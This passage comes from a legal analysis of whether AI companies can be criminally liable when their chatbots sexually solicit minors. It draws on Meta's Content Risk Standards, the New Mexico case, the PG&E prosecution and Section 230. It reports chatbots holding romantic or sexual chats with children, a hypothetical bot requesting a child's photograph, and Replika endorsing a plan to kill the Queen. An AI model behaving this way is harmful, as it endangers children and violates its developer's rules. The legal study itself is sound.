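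The provisions also cover only the state of mind. The Code attributes a prohibited act to the company if an employee, agent or officer commits it, and a bot is not obviously any of these, so a prosecutor would probably have to treat the staff's operation of the service as the prohibited act. Australia's offence of sending indecent communications to a child has an age limit too, but the Code allows necessary modifications when the defendant is a company, so an Australian court could ignore the limit more easily than a Texan one.

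### Bant's systems intentionality

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues in a broader theory called systems intentionality that a company shows its intentions through the systems, policies and practices it adopts. A system is a way of getting something done, so a court can ask what the system is for and what its operator would need to know to run it. Suppose a bank's software keeps charging fees to customers after recording their deaths. If the bank sees the complaints and leaves the software running, a court applying Bant's theory could infer that the bank intends to charge dead people, even if no employee ever planned to.

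The Australian High Court considered a case of this kind in *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company ran Captain Cook College, which enrolled students in online courses that they paid for with government loans. Recruiters had an incentive to sign up people who were unsuitable or did not understand the debt. The college had protected students by phoning them before enrolment and by withdrawing, before the debt fell due, those who had not started their coursework. In 2015, with enrolments falling, it dropped both safeguards.

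The court unanimously upheld a finding that this was unconscionable conduct. It also upheld the liability of the acting chief executive, who knew the essential facts even if he did not regard the conduct as unconscionable. Justice James Edelman, writing separately, drew on Bant's work to explain how a company's system can reveal its state of mind. That gives the theory some judicial support but does not make it a rule of criminal law, because the case was civil and unconscionable conduct does not require proof of an intention to harm.

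The college's decision resembles the companion-app company's failure to install a filter. Both organisations knew about a risk to vulnerable customers and had a safeguard that worked, but went without it for commercial reasons. The college's conduct is easier to interpret because it removed protections it had already found necessary, rather than never installing them. A company that switched its filter off after usage fell would be in almost the same position as the college.

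### Whether a learned behaviour is part of the design

If courts applied systems intentionality to AI developers, they would examine what a developer's systems were set up to produce. Those systems include its training process, behaviour policy, filters, tests and launch rules. One attraction of this theory is that the prosecutor would not have to find an engineer who wanted the bot to write to a child. Another is that it would treat a developer with 200 teams in much the same way as one with two. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a more drastic approach, which would hold developers liable for public harm and systemic risks partly through strict-liability offences.

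Systems intentionality is hard to apply to a language model because the model's behaviour may be a defect that the company did not intend. A car company that designs a weak fuel tank does not intend its customers to burn, however many cars it sells. People design each step of a loan-collection system, so the steps usually reflect what somebody wanted. But nobody writes out a language model's rules, and training can leave behaviour that the developer tried to remove. If every output counted as intended by the company, systems intentionality would become strict liability.

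Some learned behaviour follows from the design. Suppose a developer scores training replies by weighting engagement at 70% and compliance with the behaviour policy at 30%. A sexual reply to a child scores 0.9 for engagement and 0 for compliance, for a weighted total of 0.63. A safe reply scores 0.4 and 1, for a total of 0.58. Training will favour the sexual reply, although the policy forbids it. With equal weights, the totals would be 0.45 and 0.70, and training would favour the safe reply. Somebody chose the weights, and a developer who saw these results and kept those weights could not plausibly call the bot's behaviour a malfunction.

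One way to tell a defect from a design is to ask whether the company's own systems count the behaviour as a success. The bot's romantic talk with minors looks like part of the design, because the behaviour policy marked it as acceptable and training would have rewarded it. The request for a sexual photograph looks like a defect, because the testers recorded such behaviour as a failure. Calling it a defect becomes less convincing, though, if the company finds the same failure every month and ships each new version without trying to fix it.

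The launch was deliberate. The company decided to release a product that had failed 12% of its tests, and a rule that allows such a launch is part of its system even if the failures are not. Systems intentionality would therefore support a finding that the company consciously accepted the risk, which is close to recklessness. It would not show that the company's purpose was to obtain photographs from children. That result is sensible, but the theory adds little in this case, since the product head was probably reckless anyway. The theory would matter more if software had automatically released any version that passed a preset threshold, with no manager looking at the results.

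### Treating the model as an employee

A more radical solution would treat the model itself as an employee. The bot read the girl's age, wrote the sexual messages and asked for the photograph while doing the work the company had given it. If a human employee had done this in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit, the company would be guilty under *New York Central*. Just Security expects this kind of liability to become more likely as companies let AI systems make decisions. The question would then be whether a system acted within the scope of its "employment" and meant to benefit the company.

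The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed something similar in 2023, arguing that companies should answer for algorithms they control and seek to benefit from, much as they answer for employees. The proposal is appealing because companies use chatbots to do work that staff used to do, and replacing a person with software should not give the company immunity. The reasoning in *Hilton* also applies, because the threat of liability would encourage managers to supervise the bot carefully.

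Civil law already comes close to this result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. However, the tribunal found that the company had been careless about its own information, so it never had to ask what the chatbot knew or intended. As Just Security points out, the tribunal did not treat the chatbot as an employee.

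A criminal court could not avoid that question. Respondeat superior attributes an agent's crime to the company, so it presupposes an agent who can commit one. Krook notes that an AI agent lacks legal personhood, the capacity to act in the legal sense and a guilty mind. The word "agent" makes this easy to miss, because in computing it means software that carries out tasks, while in *New York Central* it meant human traffic managers. An AI agent cannot count as a senior manager under Britain's new rule, which requires a senior manager to be an individual.

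A legislature could change this, but it would have to do more than declare that AI models count as employees. It would need to say:

- which systems count, and which company employs a model that one business trains and another runs;
- what it means for a model to know something, for example whether a girl's age counts as known once she has typed it into the chat;
- how to identify a model's purpose, perhaps by asking what a person who wrote the same words in the same conversation would have intended;
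- whether the model must have meant to benefit the company, or whether it is enough that it was doing the company's work.

Most cases would depend on the third rule, which would be hard to apply fairly. In a case Krook discusses, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion bot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." He later entered royal grounds with a crossbow. Krook argues that a human who had encouraged him this way would probably have been guilty as an accomplice. A human who wrote those words might have wanted the Queen dead, but might also have been joking or humouring a fantasist. Jurors can question a human witness about this. A model will also produce an explanation, but that is just more generated text, and nobody can safely assume it describes how the first reply came about.

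An employee rule would also make companies liable much more often than the comparison with staff suggests. If the careful company's well-filtered bot still fails once in 10,000 conversations, and each failure is a criminal request, there would be about 100 offences in a million conversations. Under *Hilton*, the company's instructions against them would be no defence, so it would be guilty of all 100 even though nobody who worked there had made a careless decision.

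That amounts to strict liability, whatever the statute calls it. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing*, report that some legal theorists openly favour strict liability for deceptive statements that a company's AI produces. A legislature that wants this result would do better to create a strict-liability offence with a modest fine and a clear defence for careful companies. Courts could then decide whether the company had taken the required precautions without having to work out what a chatbot intended.

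## Proving the company's state of mind from its documents

Attribution rules determine whose knowledge and purposes count as the company's, but the prosecutor still has to prove that somebody had them. Few managers admit recklessness, and one who testifies two years after a meeting may remember it in a self-serving way. Documents are often better evidence because people usually wrote them before they expected a trial.

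### How company documents get into court

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. One reason is that the other side's lawyers cannot cross-examine a document such as a memo. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets prosecutors use a company's own statements against it, including what employees wrote about their work while employed there.

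In *United States v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co* (2016), Judge Henderson applied this rule before the trial of PG&E, a California gas and electricity company. He accepted that documents with the company's logo, and emails whose address or signature showed that an employee had written them, could count as the company's own statements. Each document still had to be relevant, and he could exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

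The rule is less useful against individuals. Suppose the safety lead in the companion-app case writes to a colleague, "The product head knows the bot isn't safe." The prosecutor can use that message against the company, but it is probably hearsay against the product head. If the safety lead sends a warning directly to the product head, the prosecutor can use it against both, because it is offered to prove that the product head was warned, whether or not the warning was correct. Henderson allowed a similar use of a government agency's urgent recommendations to PG&E, to help show the company's state of mind when it answered the agency's questions.

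### What each kind of document can prove

| Document | What it proves best | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal policy | What the company permitted, and when | Whether the people who approved it read the passage, and whether staff followed it |
| Test report | How the product failed, and how often | Who read the report, and whether real use resembles the test |
| Approval | Who made the decision, and on what date | What that person knew at the time |
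| Objection | That someone gave a specific warning before the decision | Whether the decision-maker had a good reason to reject it |
| Chat message | What one person thought at one moment | Whether the writer was serious, well informed or senior |

In the companion-app case, the red-team report proves that the testers knew about 120 failures in 1,000 conversations. If the product head never received the report, it doesn't prove that the product head knew too. But if the safety lead attached it to the request for a delay, and the product head replied, "I've seen the numbers, but we launch on Monday," the prosecutor has evidence of the danger, the warning and the decision. The reply is the most damaging of these documents because it shows that the product head had seen the results and still chose to launch.

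An objection is often the best evidence of recklessness, because whoever receives it must choose between the risk and a safer alternative. But the recipient may have had a good reason to accept the risk. If the product head replied that the filter also blocked teenagers' questions about contraception and proposed a narrower filter, a jury might find the risk justified, or at least find that launching was not a gross departure from sensible behaviour. A reply that mentioned only lost usage would be much harder to defend.

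A behaviour policy usually deserves more weight than an ordinary code of conduct, which employees can sign and forget, because the policy helps to train the model. The records of how reviewers scored sample replies could therefore be more important than the policy itself. If reviewers had repeatedly accepted romantic replies to children and cited the worked example, the company could hardly argue that the example had no effect.

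Chat messages are candid but easy to misread. "We're all going to jail for this" could be a confession or a joke, and the writer might work in a department, such as accounts, with no direct knowledge of the AI system. A prosecutor would want to know what the writer had seen and whether anyone with authority replied.

### Meta's Content Risk Standards

The best-known behaviour policy in this area is Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters reviewed in 2025. According to the Reuters report, published in Dawn as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the document. Meta confirmed that it was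 authentic.

The standards permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children and some comments on a child's attractiveness, with one example involving an eight-year-old. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also included a statement that they did not necessarily reflect ideal or even preferable outputs.

Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, and content that sexualised children, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

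The statement about ideal outputs helps Meta against any charge that requires purpose, because a company can tolerate a reply without wanting its bot to write it. But the statement could hurt Meta where the law punishes tolerance, because it suggests that the drafters knew they were permitting replies they did not consider good. A German prosecutor trying to prove acceptance of a risk, or an Australian one trying to prove tacit permission, would probably quote it.

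The age line also helps both sides. It shows an attempt to keep the bots from sexualising young children, which is evidence that doing so was not Meta's purpose. But it also shows that somebody had thought about what the bots might say to children under 13, even though Meta purports to keep children off its platforms. The Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* emphasises this contradiction. Meta would find it difficult to claim that nobody had foreseen such conversations, although foreseeing them is less than knowing that a particular child was having one.

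The approvals alone do not prove that each approver knew everything in the document. A lawyer who approves a document of more than 200 pages may have read only a summary and the ten pages about defamation. To prove that the chief ethicist or anyone else knew about the passages on children, a prosecutor would need comments, edits or emails that mentioned those passages. When many teams approve a document, each may also assume that another team has checked the difficult parts.

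This makes Meta's explanation more plausible for the people who approved the document than for those who drafted it. Several examples with an age limit between them look as if someone thought about them, whereas a single sentence can easily be a mistake. The document's version history should show who wrote the examples and whether anyone questioned them. The reviewers' scores should show whether the examples were applied in training.

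A prosecutor might also want to tell the jury that Meta removed the passages. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops parties from using later safety improvements to prove culpable conduct, so that people are not afraid to make them. Henderson held that the rule can apply in criminal trials, although some other courts have disagreed. It also held that the rule does not cover improvements a regulator has ordered. Meta changed its document after questions from journalists, who have no regulatory power, so the company would have a good argument for keeping the change out of evidence. The rule would not stop a prosecutor from proving how long the passages had been in the document before Meta removed them.

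### The New Mexico case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. Hendrix (2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*) reports that the state accused the company of making false public statements about the safety of its platforms while knowing that the platforms facilitated child sexual exploitation. The case mostly concerned Facebook and Instagram, but the state also gathered evidence about chatbots.

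Court filings alleged that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots despite warnings from safety staff. If the records proved this, they would give a prosecutor the most useful combination of documents, a warning and an approval. However, approving access to a chatbot is not the same as approving sexual messages, and much depends on what the warnings contained and whether Zuckerberg read them. An employee's message about what Zuckerberg had decided could be admissible against Meta but would probably be hearsay against Zuckerberg himself.

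The internal red-teaming results, with failure rates of up to 67%, are less useful because Meta appears not to have released the product tested. Meta can answer that the tests worked as they should, because they found a dangerous product and children never used it. The tests would matter only if Meta had released another chatbot with the same model or safeguards and the people responsible for that chatbot knew the results.

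Other documents concerned systems that recommend accounts to users. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* quotes a finding from a June 2019 internal test: "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In an October 2020 internal chat, an employee wrote that Meta's friend-suggestion feature was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections".

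These figures are specific enough to prove that some staff knew about a problem, but their meaning depends on a comparison. If 26% of the people Meta's system recommended to ordinary adults were also teenagers, it was not steering groomers towards children in particular. If the figure for ordinary adults was 6%, it was recommending teenagers to groomers more than four times as often. The 80% figure in the chat message needs even more context, because it doesn't show how many connections there were or how the writer counted them.

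In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks to children, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The New Mexico Department of Justice reports that the jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act at the maximum of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a trial without a jury to decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. In August he found that they were and ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment services for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). He also ordered Meta to stop users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. According to PPC Land, he remarked that Meta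 had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools and then had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the judge's ruling, according to TheWrap and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

The jury applied consumer-protection law and the judge ordered a remedy for a nuisance, so neither decision was a criminal conviction. State of mind mattered to some extent, since the Act allows civil penalties only for wilful violations, and IAPP's *A View from DC* explains that New Mexico's public nuisance statute requires knowledge. But that knowledge concerned the platforms' dangers and what Meta told the public about them, and the state did not have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Meta intended a chatbot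 to send a particular message to a particular child.

### Which crimes the same documents could prove

The documents suited New Mexico's case because people at Meta had made the public statements. A spokesperson who chooses the words of a safety promise can know at the time that an internal report contradicts them. Knowledge is harder to prove for chatbot messages because no employee writes them or reads them before they are sent.

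A fraud charge would keep that advantage, but federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and most users pay Meta nothing. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that Meta had deceived advertisers or investors, and prove that the people responsible for the statements intended to defraud them. That would be a strange way to punish harm to children, though prosecutors have often used fraud laws against companies when other charges were difficult.

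The Content Risk Standards would not help much to prove a charge of enticement or transferring obscene material. They are good evidence that Meta permitted romantic conversation, but such conversation is usually neither a request for illegal sexual activity nor obscene under the Miller test. They are poor evidence that Meta permitted the more serious conversations these offences cover, and Meta says its other policies prohibited sexualised role play with minors.

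New York's child-endangerment offence is a better fit, because it covers knowingly acting in a way likely to injure a child's mental or moral welfare. A prosecutor could argue that romantic conversations with a machine are likely to injure an eight-year-old, and that Meta's staff knew its bots would have such conversations because staff had written rules permitting them. These rules are stronger evidence than a failure rate, because a reply they permit is not a malfunction. But the prosecutor would have to prove that a child in New York was likely to receive such replies, that whoever approved the rules knew this, and that they knew the replies were likely to be harmful. Meta's documents might contain research on whether the replies were likely to be harmful, or might show that nobody had considered the question.

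Even if Congress had passed the GUARD Act, it would not change much, because most of the examples Meta permitted, as Reuters described them, fell short of the explicit or erotic content the Act covers.

### Which records convicted PG&E

Company documents can support a criminal conviction when the law sets out a specific duty. On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. Federal prosecutors charged the company with "knowingly and willfully" breaking pipeline-safety regulations and with obstructing the investigation that followed, but not with homicide.

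One of the regulations concerned old pipes with possible manufacturing defects. If the pressure in such a pipe rose by any amount above its highest level in the previous five years, the company had to treat the pipe as high risk and assess it properly, generally by filling it with water at high pressure. If the previous maximum was 400 pounds per square inch, the duty arose at 401. Under an internal policy document, PG&E took no action unless the pressure exceeded the old maximum by more than 10%, which in this example means above 440.

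The policy showed what PG&E did but did not prove that the company knew this was illegal, so prosecutors turned to emails and working papers. In *Opening Statement*, Hoffman (2016) told the jury that it would see an email in which an employee repeated a regulator's advice that "one pound over is one pound too much". The jury would also see a spreadsheet of 84 miles of pipeline in populated areas that had gone over the limit and had never been pressure-tested, and drafts in which other employees had put the correct rule back into a document defending the 10% allowance. The engineer who wrote that document later shredded it, Hoffman said, but copies survived on computers.

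An opening statement only previews the evidence, and PG&E disputed the conclusions. It argued that the regulations were unclear and left room for engineers' judgement, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Guilty on Charges Stemming From 2010 Blast*. That was a serious defence, because a company that misunderstands a rule in good faith has not wilfully broken it. Henderson let PG&E support it with evidence of how other pipeline operators had read the regulations. He also let prosecutors respond by showing that PG&E had helped draft the regulations and had lobbied over their content.

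PG&E's motive was financial. It continued to use corrosion surveys, which cost less than water tests but could not show whether a pipe was strong enough. Hoffman told the jury it would see an email about decisions made for "financial, not technical reasons". Henderson had ruled that prosecutors could use evidence that a desire for profit drove particular safety decisions, but could not use PG&E's reported income of $333 million in one quarter, which showed only that it was rich. In a trial over the companion app, a prosecutor could similarly use the product head's estimate of how much the filter would reduce usage, but would find it much harder to justify using the company's annual profit.

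In August 2016 the jury convicted PG&E of five of the 11 safety charges and of obstruction. The five safety convictions concerned the programme for finding and assessing threats to pipelines, including a failure to gather data when employees knew the existing data was incomplete or wrong. SFBay's *PG&E convicted of safety violations in San Bruno explosion* reports that the six acquittals were on record-keeping charges, which concerned missing records of repairs and pressure tests.

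The jury gave no reasons, but the difference makes sense. An email about a known error in a database proves that somebody knew and that the company carried on, while a missing record may mean that someone threw it away in 1975. Henderson had explained before the trial that an engineer who opens a drawer and finds the records missing does not instantly become a criminal. Another, simpler reason may be that each of the five successful charges covered several pipelines and the jury had to find a violation on only one, whereas each record-keeping charge concerned a single pipeline.

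| Charge | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring small pressure increases | The 10% policy, the regulator's advice and a list of affected pipelines | Conviction |
| Failing to gather and combine pipeline data | Emails and documents about errors in the database | Conviction |
| Failing to keep repair and test records | Mostly the absence of the records | Acquittal |
| Obstructing the investigation | A letter calling the policy an unapproved draft, and records showing that PG&E had used it | Conviction |

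PG&E's obstruction conviction came from a letter it sent in April 2011, claiming that the 10% policy it had given investigators was an unapproved draft. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*), PG&E had operated under that policy from 2009 until the day before it sent the letter. Formal approval hardly mattered, because staff had followed the policy.

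Meta described its permitted examples as errors, which raises the same question about what staff actually did. But Meta gave that explanation to journalists rather than federal investigators, and no public evidence shows it was untrue. A company that gave a regulator a similar explanation would run a serious risk of a false-statement charge if its training records showed that reviewers had deliberately applied the examples for a year. That charge would be easier to prove than one based on a chatbot's message, because a person would have written the explanation.

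According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*, the court imposed the maximum fine, only $3 million, and five years of probation under an outside monitor. No employee faced charges, which disappointed San Bruno's mayor. Prosecutors had relied on the combined knowledge of different employees and, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016), did not establish that any particular one had a guilty mind. NYU's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* describes this as the first such result in decades, so other prosecutors should not count on repeating it.

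The lack of a specific rule is probably a more important difference between an AI company's case and PG&E's than the collective theory is. PG&E's emails were incriminating because a regulation required a test that the company did not perform. No federal regulation requires a companion app to use a particular filter or stay below a particular failure rate, so the product head's emails can prove awareness of a danger but not a knowing violation of such a rule.

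### Hindsight and selective quotation

Investigators read documents after something has gone wrong, and a warning looks clearer to someone who knows it came true. Suppose a company's safety reviewers record 300 objections a year, and serious harm follows six of them. The jury will see one of those six, but the manager who received it had seen 300, 98% of which were not followed by serious harm. Pointing this out is a reasonable defence if the warning was vague, such as that a product "could be misused". The defence is much weaker if the warning was a report with a failure rate, transcripts and the estimated effect of a filter.

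Knowing about the harm can also distort how jurors read the evidence. Henderson let the PG&E jury learn about the deadly explosion because the explosion made it somewhat more likely that PG&E had maintained the pipeline badly. But he excluded pictures of the fire, accounts of the victims' injuries and the official investigators' conclusions, and he barred prosecutors from arguing that PG&E's practices had caused the explosion. In a case about the companion app, the judge might similarly tell the jury what kind of messages the girl received but exclude her parents' account of the following year if it had no bearing on what the product head knew at launch.

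Selective quotation is a problem for both sides. A prosecutor could read out Meta's example about romantic conversation and leave out the line on sexual desirability. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require it to introduce any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. This only partly protects the defence, because the rule does not require the jury to read all 200 pages, and the order in which lawyers present documents still matters. The rule also does not apply to news reports, and newspaper readers know Meta's standards mostly through the passages that Reuters chose.

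Some documents are too ambiguous to be useful even when read in full. A PG&E records manager found a box of original pipeline records outside her office, with an anonymous note from someone who would rather give them to her than to the gas operations department. Prosecutors thought this showed that employees did not trust the company with its own records. Henderson excluded the evidence because nobody knew who had written the note or what misconduct, if any, the writer had in mind. A judge could also exclude an anonymous comment in a shared document that a bot is "creepy with kids", unless the prosecutor found the writer or could show that the product head had read it.

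### From a permitted category to a single message

A policy covers a category of replies, while an offence such as enticement concerns what someone did to a child. In the companion-app case, the person who approved the worked example had permitted romantic talk, which did not cover the bot's request for a photograph.

The prosecutor might still show that the example contributed to it. Suppose that, because of the example, 40% of the bot's conversations with minors become romantic, and that it asks for a sexual photograph in 2% of those and in 0.1% of the others. The overall rate is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.001, or 0.86%. If removing the example would have prevented the romantic conversations and left the rate at 0.1%, the example made such requests nearly nine times as common.

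That would be strong evidence of causation, but not of what the approver was thinking. If a tester calculated the figures after the girl's parents complained, they prove only that the decision was bad. If the tester had sent them to the approver before the decision, they would be good evidence of recklessness, because the approver would have known that permitting one kind of conversation made a much worse kind more likely.

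These documents would still not prove a purpose of obtaining a photograph, which the federal production offence requires. The prosecutor would need a different sort of document for that, such as a message in which the approver said they wanted the photographs.

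## Checking free-speech and platform-immunity defences

A prosecutor who can prove a company's state of mind from its documents may still lose because another law protects the company. A company facing state charges would probably first invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. It would then raise free-speech and fair-notice defences.

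### State and federal charges under Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". According to Reason, if a user defames someone on Facebook, the user, not Meta, is responsible.

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, and it specifically mentions the laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. So a company could not use it against a federal charge of enticement, production or transferring obscene material to a minor. But it does bar liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it, and it has no general exception for state crimes. In 2016 a California judge dismissed pimping charges against Backpage's chief executive and owners because users had supplied the adverts. Congress added an exception in 2018, but only for conduct that also breaks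 federal laws on sex trafficking or promoting prostitution. That exception does not cover New York's child-endangerment law or Florida's harmful-communication offence, two of the more promising charges in the companion-app case.

Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists three requirements for immunity: the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and another content provider supplied that information. A chatbot company can easily meet the first requirement. It can usually meet the second if the charge concerns what the bot wrote. It might not if the charge concerns launching without a filter, since the Massachusetts court refused to protect Meta from claims about Instagram's design. Most cases would depend on the third requirement, whether another content provider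 supplied the information.

### Whether somebody else supplied the chatbot's words

A content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" are bad for AI companies, because a company can be a content provider even if someone else contributed more.

A company could argue that its model learned from text other people wrote and replies only when a user prompts it. This argument is strongest when the user supplies the substance, such as a threat to translate, or when the model quotes a web page word for word. It is much weaker when the model writes something new. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a privacy case in which the court held that the data company LiveRamp was the content provider of the dossiers on its marketplace because it was at least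 partly responsible for creating them. A model's reply is usually further from its sources than a dossier is.

The company also has to identify another provider of the content. As with New Hampshire's exemption for other people's content, it cannot name its own bot. In the companion-app case, the girl wrote that she was 13, and the company's model wrote the sexual messages and the request for a photograph. If a user had designed the character and written its explicit instructions, the company could at least name that user. A deployer that rents its model could name the developer, though the deployer's own system instructions might make it partly responsible too.

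No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's conversation. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) says courts have yet to settle whether Section 230 applies to generative AI products. The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, a civil case about fraudulent investment adverts. The plaintiffs alleged that a scammer could tell Meta's advertising tool he wanted to promise enormous weekly returns, and the tool would generate adverts with new wording and pictures. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026. He accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

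On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, Seeborg accepted the defence against plaintiffs who complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread scam adverts. A case about a companion bot resembles *Bouck* rather than *Suddeth*, because the bot writes the messages.

*Bouck* is only a trial court's decision on unproven allegations. Seeborg ultimately dismissed the case in June because a federal securities statute barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims if Meta itself had made the false statements. A prosecutor who argues that the bot's words belong to the company faces a similar risk. That argument defeats Section 230, but it also makes it easier for the company to claim the words as its own protected speech.

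Seeborg's first ruling also contains a passage that prosecutors might like to quote. Meta had pointed out that software, not a person, reviewed the adverts. Seeborg called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and could not now claim ignorance. An objection on Goldman's blog is that Seeborg never properly considered when a machine "knows" something, or whether leaving a review to software amounts to wilful blindness. This is a good objection, especially for criminal cases, since a company that automates its reviews because it has millions of adverts to check is not necessarily avoiding the truth.

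Other courts have narrowed Section 230. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that it did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge video to a child. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 gives companies a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Techdirt considers this a serious loss because, in its view, the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early. But a federal court in California held in 2024 that a platform does not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts.

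The industry does not seem confident that Section 230 protects chatbots. Character Technologies never relied on it in the *Garcia* case, and an expert told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence probably would not work for them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it does not protect chatbots, according to Reason. Public Knowledge agrees but acknowledges that others argue the opposite. A Munich court reached a similar result under German civil law in 2026. Techdirt reports that it temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, which the court considered Google's own content.

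### Speech the First Amendment does not protect

If the Section 230 defence fails, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects the bot's words. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, and states can keep children from some sexual material that adults have a right to see. For other messages, a prosecutor would need a different exception to First Amendment protection.

One First Amendment exception covers speech that is an integral part of a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union of ice peddlers picketed a Kansas City supplier to make it stop selling to non-union peddlers. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because such an agreement would have broken Missouri's law on restraint of trade. The exception needs limits, or a legislature could ban any speech it disliked and then call that speech part of the new crime. Enticement fits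 the exception well because it leads to a separate harm, either the abuse of a child or the making of an illegal image.

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court upheld a federal ban on offering or requesting child-abuse images because the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions. A bot's request for a sexual photograph of a child closely resembles the requests covered by the ban. But the ban applied only to people who acted knowingly, and the Court relied on that requirement when it rejected the argument that the ban was too broad.

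*United States v. Hansen* (2023) makes the importance of intent even clearer. Helaman Hansen had persuaded hundreds of noncitizens to pay him by falsely promising that they could become US citizens through adult adoption. He challenged a law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. Read broadly, the law would have covered a grandmother telling her grandson to stay. The Supreme Court upheld it by reading it to cover only intentional solicitation or facilitation of specific unlawful acts.

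These cases create a problem for a prosecutor in the companion-app case. The bot's message has the form of a solicitation, but solicitation loses free-speech protection largely because the speaker wants the crime to happen, and nobody at the company wanted that. The lack of intent that weakens the production charge could therefore also weaken the prosecutor's response to a free-speech defence.

Incitement is no easier to prove. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) allows a state to punish advocacy of crime only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. A bot's praise for a user's plan to attack someone next month fails the imminence test, and "directed to" suggests a purpose that a company usually lacks.

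Free-speech law treats practical instructions differently from advocacy. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. The case would have been much harder without that concession, and OpenAI has made no such concession about ChatGPT's answers to the Florida gunman.

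### Recklessness when no human chose the words

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerns threats, but its reasoning affects any law that punishes a company for a bot's words. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which frightened her badly. Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, whatever he understood. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove he was at least reckless about whether others would see his messages as threats of violence.

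True threats have no constitutional protection, but the speaker's state of mind still matters because the Court was concerned that people who could go to prison for an innocent misjudgement would avoid saying lawful things that come close to the line. The bookseller in *Smith v. California* won for a similar reason.

AI companies can make the same argument about their filters. Suppose a stricter setting would stop ten more illegal messages in every 100,000 conversations but would also block 2,000 harmless conversations. A company that is guilty whenever an illegal message gets through will choose the stricter setting, despite the loss to its users. If it were guilty only when reckless, it could weigh that loss against the benefit of stopping the illegal messages. *Counterman* is therefore a serious obstacle to any version of Florida's proposal that relies on control alone, at least for outputs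 that are speech. The GUARD Act's recklessness test would meet the *Counterman* standard.

It is less clear what the company must be reckless about. Counterman chose every word he sent, so the jury could ask what he realised about those words. No employee had a particular message in mind when the companion bot wrote to the girl. A court could instead ask whether the product head consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the bot would send messages of that kind, and the 120 failures in testing would be strong evidence. The defence would object that knowing a failure rate is different from being aware of a particular statement. But the people who set a filter decide about categories of messages, so it seems reasonable to judge their recklessness by category too.

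### Who is speaking

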